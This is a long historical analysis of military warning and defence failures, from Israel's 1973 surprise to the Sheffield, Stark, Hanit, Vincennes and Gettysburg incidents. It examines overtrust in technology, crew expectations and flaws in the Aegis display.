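Egypt hid its preparations inside its annual manoeuvres. Units marched to the canal to train and left some of their men behind when they withdrew. The government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 soldiers, and it told commanders the date of the attack as late as possible: division commanders on 3 October, battalion commanders on the 5th, and platoon commanders six hours beforehand. Robert Bolia, in *Overreliance on Technology in Warfare* (2004), says the high command did not send its real orders by radio, while Israeli listening posts picked up false messages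 about leave and pilgrimages. On 4 October, however, Israel intercepted an order telling Egyptian troops to break the Ramadan fast, and aerial photographs showed more artillery, tanks and bridging equipment beside the canal. Israeli analysts attributed the build-up to the exercise and ignored the order.

The previous false alarm made it harder to object to military intelligence's advice. In May, Elazar had persuaded the government to mobilise some reservists against that advice, at great expense, and no war came. In October, according to Gawrych, senior commanders questioned the same advice much less closely.

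Late on 4 October, Israel learned that Soviet aircraft were coming to evacuate the families of Soviet officials from Egypt and Syria. None of Elazar's senior officers could explain this. Even Zeira wavered before returning to his view that Syria would not fight alone and Egypt would not fight without a stronger air force. Elazar cancelled leave, put the regular army on its highest alert and sent the rest of an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front. He did not ask for the reserves. According to The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'*, he said that day that Israel lacked sufficient proof that its enemies did not intend to attack. He still expected a definite warning before any attack.

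### The morning of 6 October

The warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who was spying for Israel. Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had flown to London to meet him. Most of the times below come from the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. The time of Zeira's notice comes from the Agranat Commission, and the times of the crossing come from Gawrych.

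| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:50 | Prime Minister Golda Meir's military secretary wakes her with Zamir's message that Egypt and Syria will attack that evening |
| About 04:30 | Zeira notifies the army that war will begin at 18:00 |
| 08:05 | Meir meets Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers |
| 10:15 | Meir promises the American ambassador that Israel will not strike first |
| 12:00 | The cabinet meets, and Dayan tells ministers to expect war at 18:00 |
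| About 14:00 | Sirens interrupt the cabinet as Egypt and Syria open fire |
| 14:20 | The first Egyptian assault boats cross the canal |
| 14:30 | Egyptian infantry reach the east bank |

At the 08:05 meeting Elazar asked for a large mobilisation and an air strike on Syria before the attack began. According to the minutes quoted in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, he asked for 200,000 reservists, while Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000. Gawrych gives the figures as 100,000 to 120,000 for Elazar and 70,000 for Dayan. Dayan feared that if Israel called up all its reserves before anyone had fired a shot, other countries would call it the aggressor. He thought the rest could follow that night if necessary. Elazar answered that the number made no diplomatic difference, since people would blame Israel anyway. Zeira still doubted that Sadat would go through with the attack.

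Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves, saying that Israel had to be in the best possible position if war came. She agreed with Dayan that Israel should not strike first, because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support.

The meeting ended at 09:20, nearly five hours after Zeira's notice and less than five hours before the attack. Even an immediate decision after the notice would have given the reservists only about nine and a half hours, instead of the promised 48. Most of the delay came before Saturday. Israel had detected the build-up but had not recognised it as preparation for an attack, so Elazar had not asked for the reserves to be called up.

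Egypt opened the attack with 2,000 guns and sent 8,000 men across the canal in the first wave. Over the next few days more than 100,000 combat troops and 1,020 tanks followed. The Dovecote plan provided for only about 800 infantry in the canal forts and a single brigade of 110 tanks close behind them. Some of the men in the forts were reservists from a second-line Jerusalem unit doing a month's duty, and The Jerusalem Post's *Facing Apocalypse* says they had brought books, playing cards and fishing poles. The Agranat Commission found that the tanks were not in their planned positions in time, partly because nobody had given clear orders that morning. The four-hour error about the attack's start time made the delay worse.

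After the shooting began, communications between the front and Meir's office broke down, and the news that reached her that evening was far more encouraging than the real situation. Israel recovered, pushing the Syrians back beyond the old ceasefire line and surrounding an Egyptian army. But according to Bolia, only 208 Egyptians were killed in the crossing, when their commanders had expected around 10,000.

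### Who and what the inquiry blamed

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: stubborn adherence to the conception, Zeira's baseless promise of warning, and the misreading of numerous reports in the days before the war. It also criticised the government's reliance on military intelligence alone for assessments, which left ministers without a second opinion. It recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and Elazar. In its view, Elazar should have asked for a partial call-up at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning. It found that Dayan had reasonably relied on his military advisers and praised Meir for deciding quickly on Saturday.

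Many Israelis thought this unfair, as the Jewish news agency JTA reported at the time in *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report Many See Elazar As Scapegoat*. JTA later reported the view that the commission had whitewashed the politicians. Kipnis also places more of the blame on Meir and Dayan. He argues that they believed Sadat would give secret diplomacy a chance first, and that with an election weeks away this belief guided them more than any intelligence assessment. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, says that Elazar and Dayan underestimated how hard the regular army would find it to hold until the reserves came. This would have made a late call-up seem less dangerous than it was, whatever they believed about the warning.

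### Overtrust or a wrong theory of the enemy

Bolia treats the war as a case of overreliance on technology and connects it with research on complacency among users of automated systems. His own evidence from 4 October fits that description poorly. The cameras and listening posts produced accurate signs of an attack, but analysts dismissed them because they wrongly believed Egypt would not attack.

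The same belief explains Zeira's failure. He knew when the devices were off, so their silence during those days cannot have misled him. He told the commission that the devices were his insurance in case his researchers were wrong, but he was too sure of the researchers to use them.

The case for overtrust is strongest for Elazar. He was uneasy and had already reinforced the front, but he said after the war that hearing nothing from the devices had convinced him all was well. If he had known how little the lack of warnings proved, he might well have asked for reserves on Thursday or Friday. However, he gave this account when he had good reason to shift the blame to Zeira, and the commission thought the evidence he already had justified a partial call-up. Part of his mistake was also trusting Zeira's word. He may have correctly judged what the devices could do when switched on, and been wrong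 only about whether they were on. A status report that did not pass through Zeira would have corrected that.

Dayan said his belief that Egypt could not surprise Israel rested largely on the devices. That belief may explain his calm during the week, but it can't explain his objection on Saturday, when he had Zamir's warning and was worried about foreign opinion.

The planners relied too heavily on an institution. They treated the promise of 48 hours' warning as a fact and prepared no adequate defence in case it failed. They believed that regular troops would hold the line, which the Israel Democracy Institute compares with Israel's faith in technology before October 2023. The conception made the promise seem safe, and confidence in the special means made it harder to doubt. None of this required automation. Elazar made an omission error much like those of the students in Skitka's experiments,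 although the devices whose silence he relied on were silent because another officer had decided not to use them.

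## Three warships hit by missiles their defences did not stop: Sheffield, Stark and Hanit

A warship's crew under missile attack has only minutes to discover that a defence is off, whereas David Elazar had most of a week in 1973 to discover that Israel's listening devices were off. Anti-ship missiles hit HMS Sheffield in 1982, USS Stark in 1987 and INS Hanit in 2006, killing 61 sailors in total, while some of each ship's defences were unused, off or in standby. A crew may leave a defence idle because they expect other equipment to warn them in time, or because they don't believe anyone will attack. The equipment may also have been unable to detect the missile, whatever the crew believed.

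### What protects a ship from a sea-skimming missile

An anti-ship missile such as the French-built Exocet flies a few metres above the waves, and the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for much of its flight. The distance at which a radar can see a low object is roughly:

distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√height of radar + √height of object), with both heights in metres

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 3 metres from about 26 kilometres away. The Exocet flies at about 600 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, so it covers that distance in about a minute and a half.

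The ship's best chance is often to detect the aircraft before it fires, using radar or a warning receiver. The receiver picks up the attacker's radar and later the missile's homing radar, though an Exocet may not switch this on until near the end of its flight. Once a missile is on its way, the crew can launch chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that gives it a false target. Interceptor missiles can shoot down aircraft and, on some ships, incoming missiles. The last defence is a rapid-fire gun such as the American Phalanx, which finds targets with its own radar and has an automatic mode.

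Crews have reasons to hold back each of these defences. Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at a low-flying friendly aircraft. A ship carries a limited stock of chaff. Its own radio transmissions can drown out the signals its warning receiver is meant to detect, and an alarm that sounds too often distracts the operator. Aiming a fire-control radar at an aircraft signals to the pilot that the ship may be about to shoot. When no attack is coming, using the defences has these drawbacks and no benefit, so a crew that expects a quiet evening will tend to have fewer of them ready.

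### HMS Sheffield, 4 May 1982

Britain sent the destroyer Sheffield south with the first ships of its task force after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands. According to the official despatch in The Gazette, on 4 May it was about 60 miles off the islands' south-east coast on anti-air picket duty, watching for aircraft on behalf of the rest of the force.

Sheffield's crew wrongly believed that Argentina's jets could not yet carry Exocet missiles. Nick Batho, the ship's anti-air warfare officer, posted an account online in 2006, which the defence website Strasam retells in *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*. He recalled secret reports that Argentina had air-launched Exocets but had not managed to fit them to its Super Étendards. He therefore expected bombers, whose pilots would have to see the ship to hit it, and thought Sheffield was safe if the cloud was low. The task group's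 commanders evidently took the Exocet more seriously, since an RAF account published by the Old Cranwellians describes the Super Étendard armed with Exocet as the combination they feared most.

An Argentine patrol aircraft found Sheffield just after 07:50 and tracked it, according to Ash's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy*. Two Super Étendards took off at 09:45, flew low and fired their missiles at around 11:00. Sandboxx gives the time as 11:04 and the range as 20 to 30 miles, which an Exocet takes two to three minutes to fly.

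Batho was not in the operations room when the warning came. He had gone up to the bridge because he doubted a junior officer's report of the cloud height. On the way back he stopped at his cabin to check details of Argentine bombsights, then talked to some of the crew in the wardroom. A loudspeaker call brought him back to the operations room, where a colleague told him that another British ship had reported the radar of a Super Étendard. He asked whether any British fighters were on that bearing and was told there were none. By then his screen was cluttered with automatic tracks. The operator of Sheffield's Sea Dart anti-aircraft missiles tried and failed to lock the guidance radar on to a target. One Exocet hit the ship amidships, killing 20 of the crew, and the ship sank six days later.

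Nobody had fired chaff. Batho said this was because he still expected bombs and the ship had only 48 chaff rockets, enough for three full patterns of 16. There had also been many reports of the same enemy radar in the preceding days, all of which had turned out to be British Sea Harriers. If the crew had fired a full pattern at each report, they would have run out of rockets after three false alarms.

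Sheffield's own warning receiver gave no warning at first, because the ship's satellite link was transmitting on the frequencies that the Argentine radar used. After days without an attack, the ship had taken what Batho called a calculated risk and used the link to receive its messages. He had expected a colleague to shut the link down as soon as anyone reported the enemy radar. The receiver picked up an Exocet's homing radar just after the impact, and he took this as evidence that his colleague had shut the link down.

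In a 1982 interview transcribed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Admiral Lewin, the head of Britain's armed forces, denied that human error had played any part in the loss of Sheffield and put it down to a "small percentage of bad luck". The board of inquiry was more critical. The Ministry of Defence published a redacted version of its findings in 2006 but withheld the witness statements, according to MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006). The fuller file, The National Archives' *Board of Inquiry into the loss of HMS Sheffield*, opened only in September 2017. It showed that the ship was "not fully prepared", as quoted by Ash. Sandboxx reports that weapons were unmanned and unloaded, and that nobody had told the captain of the danger. The board believed that quick and correct reactions might have foiled the attack, according to the UK Defence Journal.

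Batho accepted that leaving the operations room was a serious error of judgement and apologised for it, but said nobody could be certain that staying would have changed the result. He added that the captain was a submariner who had joined partway through the deployment, and that the second-in-command was a helicopter pilot. On most ships these two would have taken turns running the operations room, but he said neither knew enough about air defence to do it. He also said the crew had had almost no practice against real aircraft. Commanders had forbidden them to lock on to Sea Harriers, because Argentina had destroyers of the same class. In The Independent's *Admiralty 'ignorance led to loss of Falklands warship'*, Commander Ward, who led a Sea Harrier squadron, blames the admiral's staff, who he says had sent Sheffield's fighter cover 120 miles away to look for ships. This fits the answer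 Batho received when he asked about fighters.

Too much trust in equipment explains little of this. A warning did arrive, and the officers doubted it because earlier ones had been false. That is closer to algorithm aversion, although their scepticism was understandable after so many false reports. Chaff was too scarce to fire at every doubtful warning, but the officers could have called the captain and sent the crew to action stations without using any. A wrong belief about the enemy mattered more, since it led Batho to spend his time on clouds and bombsights and to assume that he would have time to return if an attack came. It is uncertain whether an alert crew would have saved the ship, because the guidance radar could not lock on and chaff doesn't always work.

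### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

The American frigate Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. According to a May 1988 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, Iraqi jets flew 330 missions against shipping there in nine months and hit 40 ships. None was an American warship, and the United States was in practice helping Iraq. Iraqi jets flew over American ships every day.

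Stark's officers had nevertheless heard about the danger. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, found that a February briefing had rated a deliberate attack on an American ship as unlikely but an indiscriminate one as a significant danger (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted report). Another briefing taught the crew how to recognise an Iraqi jet on a ship-attack profile, the flight pattern that usually came before a strike. Intelligence messages repeated the warning in the week of the attack, and on 16 May Brindel attended a briefing about recent Iraqi flights. The rules of engagement allowed him to defend the ship before it was hit.

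On the evening of 17 May, many of Stark's defences were not ready. The automatic tracker for its air-search radar was broken, so an operator tracked aircraft by hand. Phalanx and one of the ship's two fire-control radars were in standby. Phalanx's operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50, and nobody sat at the weapons control console. A sailor had to leave the operations room and go up on deck to arm the chaff launchers. *Proceedings* adds that the warning receiver's operator had turned off its audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. Brindel also believed he had set a higher state of readiness than his watch officers thought they were keeping.

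The times below come from Sharp's findings and the account in *Proceedings*. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was the tactical action officer, in charge of the operations room.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 20:00 | An American radar plane warns Stark of an Iraqi Mirage jet about 200 nautical miles away |
| 20:15 | Brindel tells Moncrief to keep a close eye on it |
| 20:58 | Stark's own radar detects the jet at 70 nautical miles |
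| 21:02 | An operator tells Moncrief that the jet will pass within 4 nautical miles, and its radar locks on to Stark for several seconds |
| 21:03 | The operator asks to send a radio warning, and Moncrief answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the operations room notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires an Exocet, a lookout reports a bright light, and Moncrief notices the turn and has an officer call the captain |
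| 21:08 | The pilot fires a second Exocet, and Stark's crew radio two challenges and arm the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | The crew lock a fire-control radar on to the jet, and the two missiles hit 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The first missile hit Stark eleven minutes after the ship's own radar detected the Iraqi jet, four minutes after the jet turned and about two minutes after the launch. The crew never fired a weapon or chaff, and thirty-seven sailors died. Iraq maintained that its pilot had believed the target was inside a war zone declared by Iran, but the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that American tracking data put Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it.

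Sharp found that Moncrief gave little or no credence to the idea that the jet would attack, even though he knew it could carry Exocets. As the jet approached, his team prepared to collect data for the routine report they would have to send headquarters after warning an aircraft. The ship's second-in-command came into the room five minutes before the hit to discuss administrative business, waited because Moncrief looked busy, and did not ask what was going on.

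Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons and sensors could have defended it before the first hit if the crew had used them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. He accused Brindel of laxness. He had recommended a court-martial for Brindel, according to the same newspaper's *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*, but the Navy let both Brindel and Moncrief resign instead. The newspaper described a separate inquiry by House Armed Services Committee staff as also pointing towards negligence. *Proceedings* gives that inquiry less weight than Sharp's because Stark's officers declined to talk to the staff, who could interview only enlisted sailors.

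Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that his defences had been fully operational but that he had no time to use them. He said the first warning of a missile came when a lookout saw it seconds before impact, and that the crew were switching Phalanx to automatic when it hit. He also pointed out that the rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. Sharp's findings contradict parts of this account. Phalanx stayed in standby throughout and had been intermittently failing one of its tests because of a badly connected wire. Brindel said he was in the command centre during the attack, but Sharp found that he was in his cabin until the first missile struck.

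Brindel had a better case on the missiles themselves, because neither the air-search radar nor the warning receiver alerted the crew to either Exocet. Phalanx gave no alarm either, although officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, that it should have sounded one even in manual mode. *Proceedings* suggests that the missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone, which the crew could have moved by turning the ship. It also describes trials off Puerto Rico on 14 May, in which Stark's class of frigate sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets. A crew that waited for a clear sign of a missile could therefore react too late.

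Stark's crew could have known they were in danger without seeing the missile. The same week, an Iraqi Mirage approached the American destroyer Coontz. When the jet was 39 miles away, Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited, they turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards them, so nobody knows how they would have handled an attack. But they took the precautions that Stark's crew omitted, in the same waters and against the same kind of aircraft.

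*Proceedings* uses the contrast to criticise Moncrief's choices but does not blame the crew alone. It argues that the whole American force in the Gulf discounted the air threat. Commanders worried most about mines and the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly jet, and newly arrived crews picked up the assumption that American radar planes were adequately monitoring the airspace.

This last assumption is the strongest evidence of overtrust on Stark, but the radar plane did find the jet and reported it for an hour. If Moncrief had known exactly how often his sensors lost an Exocet, he would have had more reason to act early against a jet he thought hostile, but he didn't think this one was. When he changed his mind, only a few minutes remained, and the crew lost them because it was poorly prepared. The following year, the captain of another American ship in the Gulf had Stark in mind when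 an unidentified aircraft approached.

### INS Hanit, 14 July 2006

Two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Israeli missile ship Hanit was patrolling off Beirut as part of a blockade. It was one of the navy's most advanced ships and, according to the Jerusalem Post, carried Barak anti-missile interceptors and an electronic jammer. Ynetnews reports that the crew were getting ready for Sabbath dinner at 20:45 when they heard a loud explosion, and that for the first few minutes they did not know what had hit them. Hezbollah had fired a C-802, a Chinese-designed radar-guided missile supplied by Iran. Four sailors died. Published accounts mention no sign of the missile before it hit.

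The next day, an Israeli navy officer told reporters that the navy had known of no missile threat in the area and that the crew had acted accordingly, Greenberg reported in *Inquiry*. The Hanit's interception system was off because Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Navy sources added that it would have been on if they had known what weapons Hezbollah had. On this account, the crew switched the system off because it endangered Israeli pilots and they saw no missile threat.

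Later findings were more critical of the Hanit's crew. Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reports that an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences about an hour before the hit without telling the commander. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, citing Defense News, identifies him as the electronic warfare officer and says he put the active defences into standby. An early American account from the U.S. Naval Institute (2006) said the commander had "apparently" made the decision himself, but that wording is tentative, and the inquiry's version deserves more weight. The officer may have been thinking of the aircraft overhead, so the two explanations can both be true.

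The army's inquiry also changed its emphasis. Brigadier General Nir Maor's committee at first cited a major intelligence flaw and recommended no sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack*. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was dissatisfied and asked for more work. In Ynetnews' *IDF source*, a senior officer conceded that nobody could have predicted this particular attack but said the navy's commanders should at least have considered the possibility during a war. The final findings, quoted in Kessner's *Committee*, blamed deficiencies in how the forces understood "the operational reality". A Haaretz article of August 2006, reposted as DefenceTalk's *The Lessons of War, Israeli Navy was warned* (2006), had already claimed in its headline that the navy received a warning. If it did, the navy's claim of ignorance would mean that someone ignored the warning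 or failed to pass it on.

Halutz reprimanded several officers but dismissed none, Katz reported in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. The officer who had deactivated the system stayed in the service, and the ship's commander lost the chance of another combat post.

Hanit's commander may have made the same mistake as Elazar in 1973 and assumed that his defences were on. Had he known they were off, he might still have agreed with his officer, because the navy had not warned its crews of a missile threat and Israeli aircraft were still overhead. The false belief that Hezbollah posed no missile threat was probably the deeper cause, but the officer's failure to report removed the one chance a more cautious commander would have had to question that belief.

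A Defense News article, reposted on a forum as *Full details of the Hezbullah INS Hanit kill* (Herc the Merc, 2007), reported that the inquiry cleared Hanit's technology. The navy and the manufacturers had said the same from the start. This is fair insofar as the interceptor was in standby, but it doesn't show that the interceptor would have hit the missile. According to Admiralty Trilogy, the missile came from directly astern and probably clipped a safety railing before it exploded just above the deck. A direct hit would have crippled the ship.

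## Two Aegis cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

Will Rogers III, captain of the American cruiser Vincennes, had the attack on Stark in mind. On 3 July 1988 his crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 the crew of another cruiser, Gettysburg, mistook two US Navy jets for cruise missiles and shot one down. Both crews fired at aircraft that posed no threat, whereas Stark's officers had doubted a real threat until it was too late to respond. In both cases, information that might have stopped the captain did not reach him.

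### What Aegis does and what it leaves to the crew

Both ships had Aegis, which links a powerful radar to computers, displays and interceptor missiles. The radar can follow many aircraft at once. The computers give each one a track number, exchange tracks with other ships over a data link, and help the crew direct missiles at the targets they choose. In 1988 the computers could not recognise types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that people still had to judge this themselves. Vincennes's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

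According to the Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), officers on the *Vincennes* sat in front of four large screens that showed a map with a symbol for each track. A sailor could attach a written label to any symbol, but the screens could not show an aircraft's altitude as it changed. To see the altitude, an officer had to select the track and read a number on a smaller display at his console.

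### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Vincennes's crew had reasons to expect an air attack. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, during a battle with the US Navy. In late June, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there, and the crew had received intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend. After the attack on Stark, American commanders had revised the rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for the enemy to shoot first. They had also told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

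Few of the aircraft that American ships challenged were civilian. Of the 150 they challenged by radio between 2 June and 2 July, 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. But airliners were common in the region, with more than 1,700 commercial flights crossing it each week.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired towards Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, Elmer Montgomery, chased the boats and opened fire at 10:13. Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. At 10:17, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The table compares the data on the ship's tapes with the crew's actions, using Iranian local time.

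| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 nautical miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14, and another sailor puts that label on the large screen |
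| 10:21 | 29 nautical miles, 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away, and he agrees but orders a warning first |
| 10:22 | 20 nautical miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 nautical miles, 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending begin late in this minute |
| 10:24:05 | Just under 12 nautical miles, more than 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
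| 10:24:43 | 8 nautical miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hits |

The airliner climbed throughout, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, and kept sending identification code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

The F-14 label came from a second code. The identification supervisor questioned the aircraft with a separate device that picked up replies from one chosen distance. He set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that morning because of atmospheric conditions, so the device could pick up a military aircraft on the ground there. It displayed code 1100 in Mode II, which military aircraft use, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached another aircraft's code to the airliner.

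One officer saw that the aircraft's altitude was slowly rising, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but he was also directing a gun battle. At 10:20 a round had jammed in one of the ship's two main guns, and the crew turned the ship so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

The most damaging reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the senior officers informed about aircraft. He announced over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and repeated this at every gap in the conversation, reportedly shouting by the end. His own display should have shown a climb. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names as Lustig, passed the reports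 on without checking his own display. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

Sailors on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly saw that the aircraft was climbing. Two of them recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight and telling the officer in charge of their operations room, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, and turned his attention elsewhere. Nothing in Fogarty's timeline suggests that anyone told Rogers any of this.

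The crew's errors then passed up the chain of command. Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and its written account described the target as descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its usual corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared Crowe's three claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

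### Stress in the crew or flaws in the display

When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the crew, not Aegis. Fogarty found that the system had worked as designed, and added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's reports differed from that data. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. A sailor who believes that an F-14 is ignoring his warnings expects it to dive, and may misread a number to match. Nobody on Vincennes appears to have distrusted the radar, and Lustig never looked at the correct altitude, so this was not algorithm aversion.

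Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on how the Navy bought the system. In *Machine Failing*, he argues that the American armed forces often let contractors develop software in a fixed sequence, from written requirements to design, coding and testing. Users can try the software only near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. The contractor RCA developed Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and remembers screaming at his boss about it in the mid-1970s. Without that indicator, an operator had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in his head or on paper. Jaffe said the Navy reviewed the requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

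Ding also cites a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, on how the Navy tested Aegis. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced the answers. The auditors found that crews in the tests could work out roughly when and from which direction a threat would appear.

Fogarty's evidence supports much of this argument, although he did not investigate procurement and, as Ding points out, never mentions RCA. The large screen showed the crew's wrong label, "F-14", but could not show the radar's correct altitude. Fogarty recommended adding altitude, and Crowe wanted the screen to show "ascending" or "descending", much as Jaffe had proposed more than a decade earlier. Fogarty also recommended finding a way to make the identification device follow a selected aircraft automatically, which would have prevented the supervisor's mistake.

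The ship's tapes show other trouble with the controls. A sailor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, without success, because an officer had not finished authorising it. When the computer prompted that officer to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button five times before finding the right one. His mistakes may reflect his training as much as the design of the controls. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer from that position to the adviser's seat beside him, and the replacement was inexperienced. The adviser also had to talk to the task force commander by radio, which Fogarty thought made it harder for him to assess the aircraft for himself.

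However, a poor display can't fully explain the false altitude. Between 10:19 and 10:22, Vincennes's own radio warnings gave the aircraft's height as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. Sailors were reading the right numbers off their displays and broadcasting them, but nobody put the numbers together and told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. An indicator like Jaffe's would have shown the climb, but an adviser who wasn't looking at his display would have missed it unless it had been on the large screen.

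The crew of Vincennes may also have confused track numbers. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, and Sides numbered it 4131. The computers correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. A British ship on the data link then used 4474 for an American strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which Ding describes, sailors who asked about 4474 may have received the altitude of the strike aircraft as it descended to land on a carrier.

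Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. But someone could still have used the old number, 4474, and his timeline records that an operator on Vincennes selected it for five seconds at 10:22. The aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was doing about 360. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, which makes the theory more plausible. However, the operator's display would also have shown that the other aircraft was 110 nautical miles away, and he was not the man who reported the descent. Fogarty suggested a simpler possibility, that the petty officer had confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing.

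### How much the errors mattered

Crowe thought neither the F-14 label nor the false altitude had been critical. Without the label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy approaching the ship and not answering. The reports of a descent had begun only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. But General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

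Rogers's behaviour gives some support to Crist. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because his crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was evidently still looking for confirmation, and a dive towards the ship would have seemed to provide it. But he also believed his missiles became less effective inside 10 nautical miles, so he might have fired even if he had known the aircraft was climbing.

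The aircraft also did not answer warnings, but this should have changed Rogers's estimate very little, because silence was likely from an airliner as well as from an attacker. Many of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and a briefing for arriving ships had said that airliners would not answer there. The rest went out on the civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy to monitor so soon after take-off. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

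Overtrust in a machine played a limited role. The crew might have doubted the F-14 label if they had known that the identification device could pick up another aircraft's code. They didn't know this because of poor training and design, and in Crowe's view they would have fired anyway. Expectation played a larger role because it made the label believable. Lustig admitted that the holiday warning and the recent F-14 flights had influenced his judgement.

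Fogarty found no negligence by any American, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. Crist had reported an administrative censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn, according to the official copy of Fogarty's report.

### Gettysburg and the missing friendly signal

In December 2024 Gettysburg ran air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ships were in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had tried to attack US Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

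TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what followed, drawing on the Navy's investigation. Shortly before 2 a.m., a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets was approaching the carrier to land. Its pilot saw Gettysburg launch a missile and thought it was aimed at a Houthi weapon, but the missile then turned towards him. He and his crewmate ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them both up.

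The crew of a second Super Hornet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot accelerated with his hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before it could hit. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to Business Insider.

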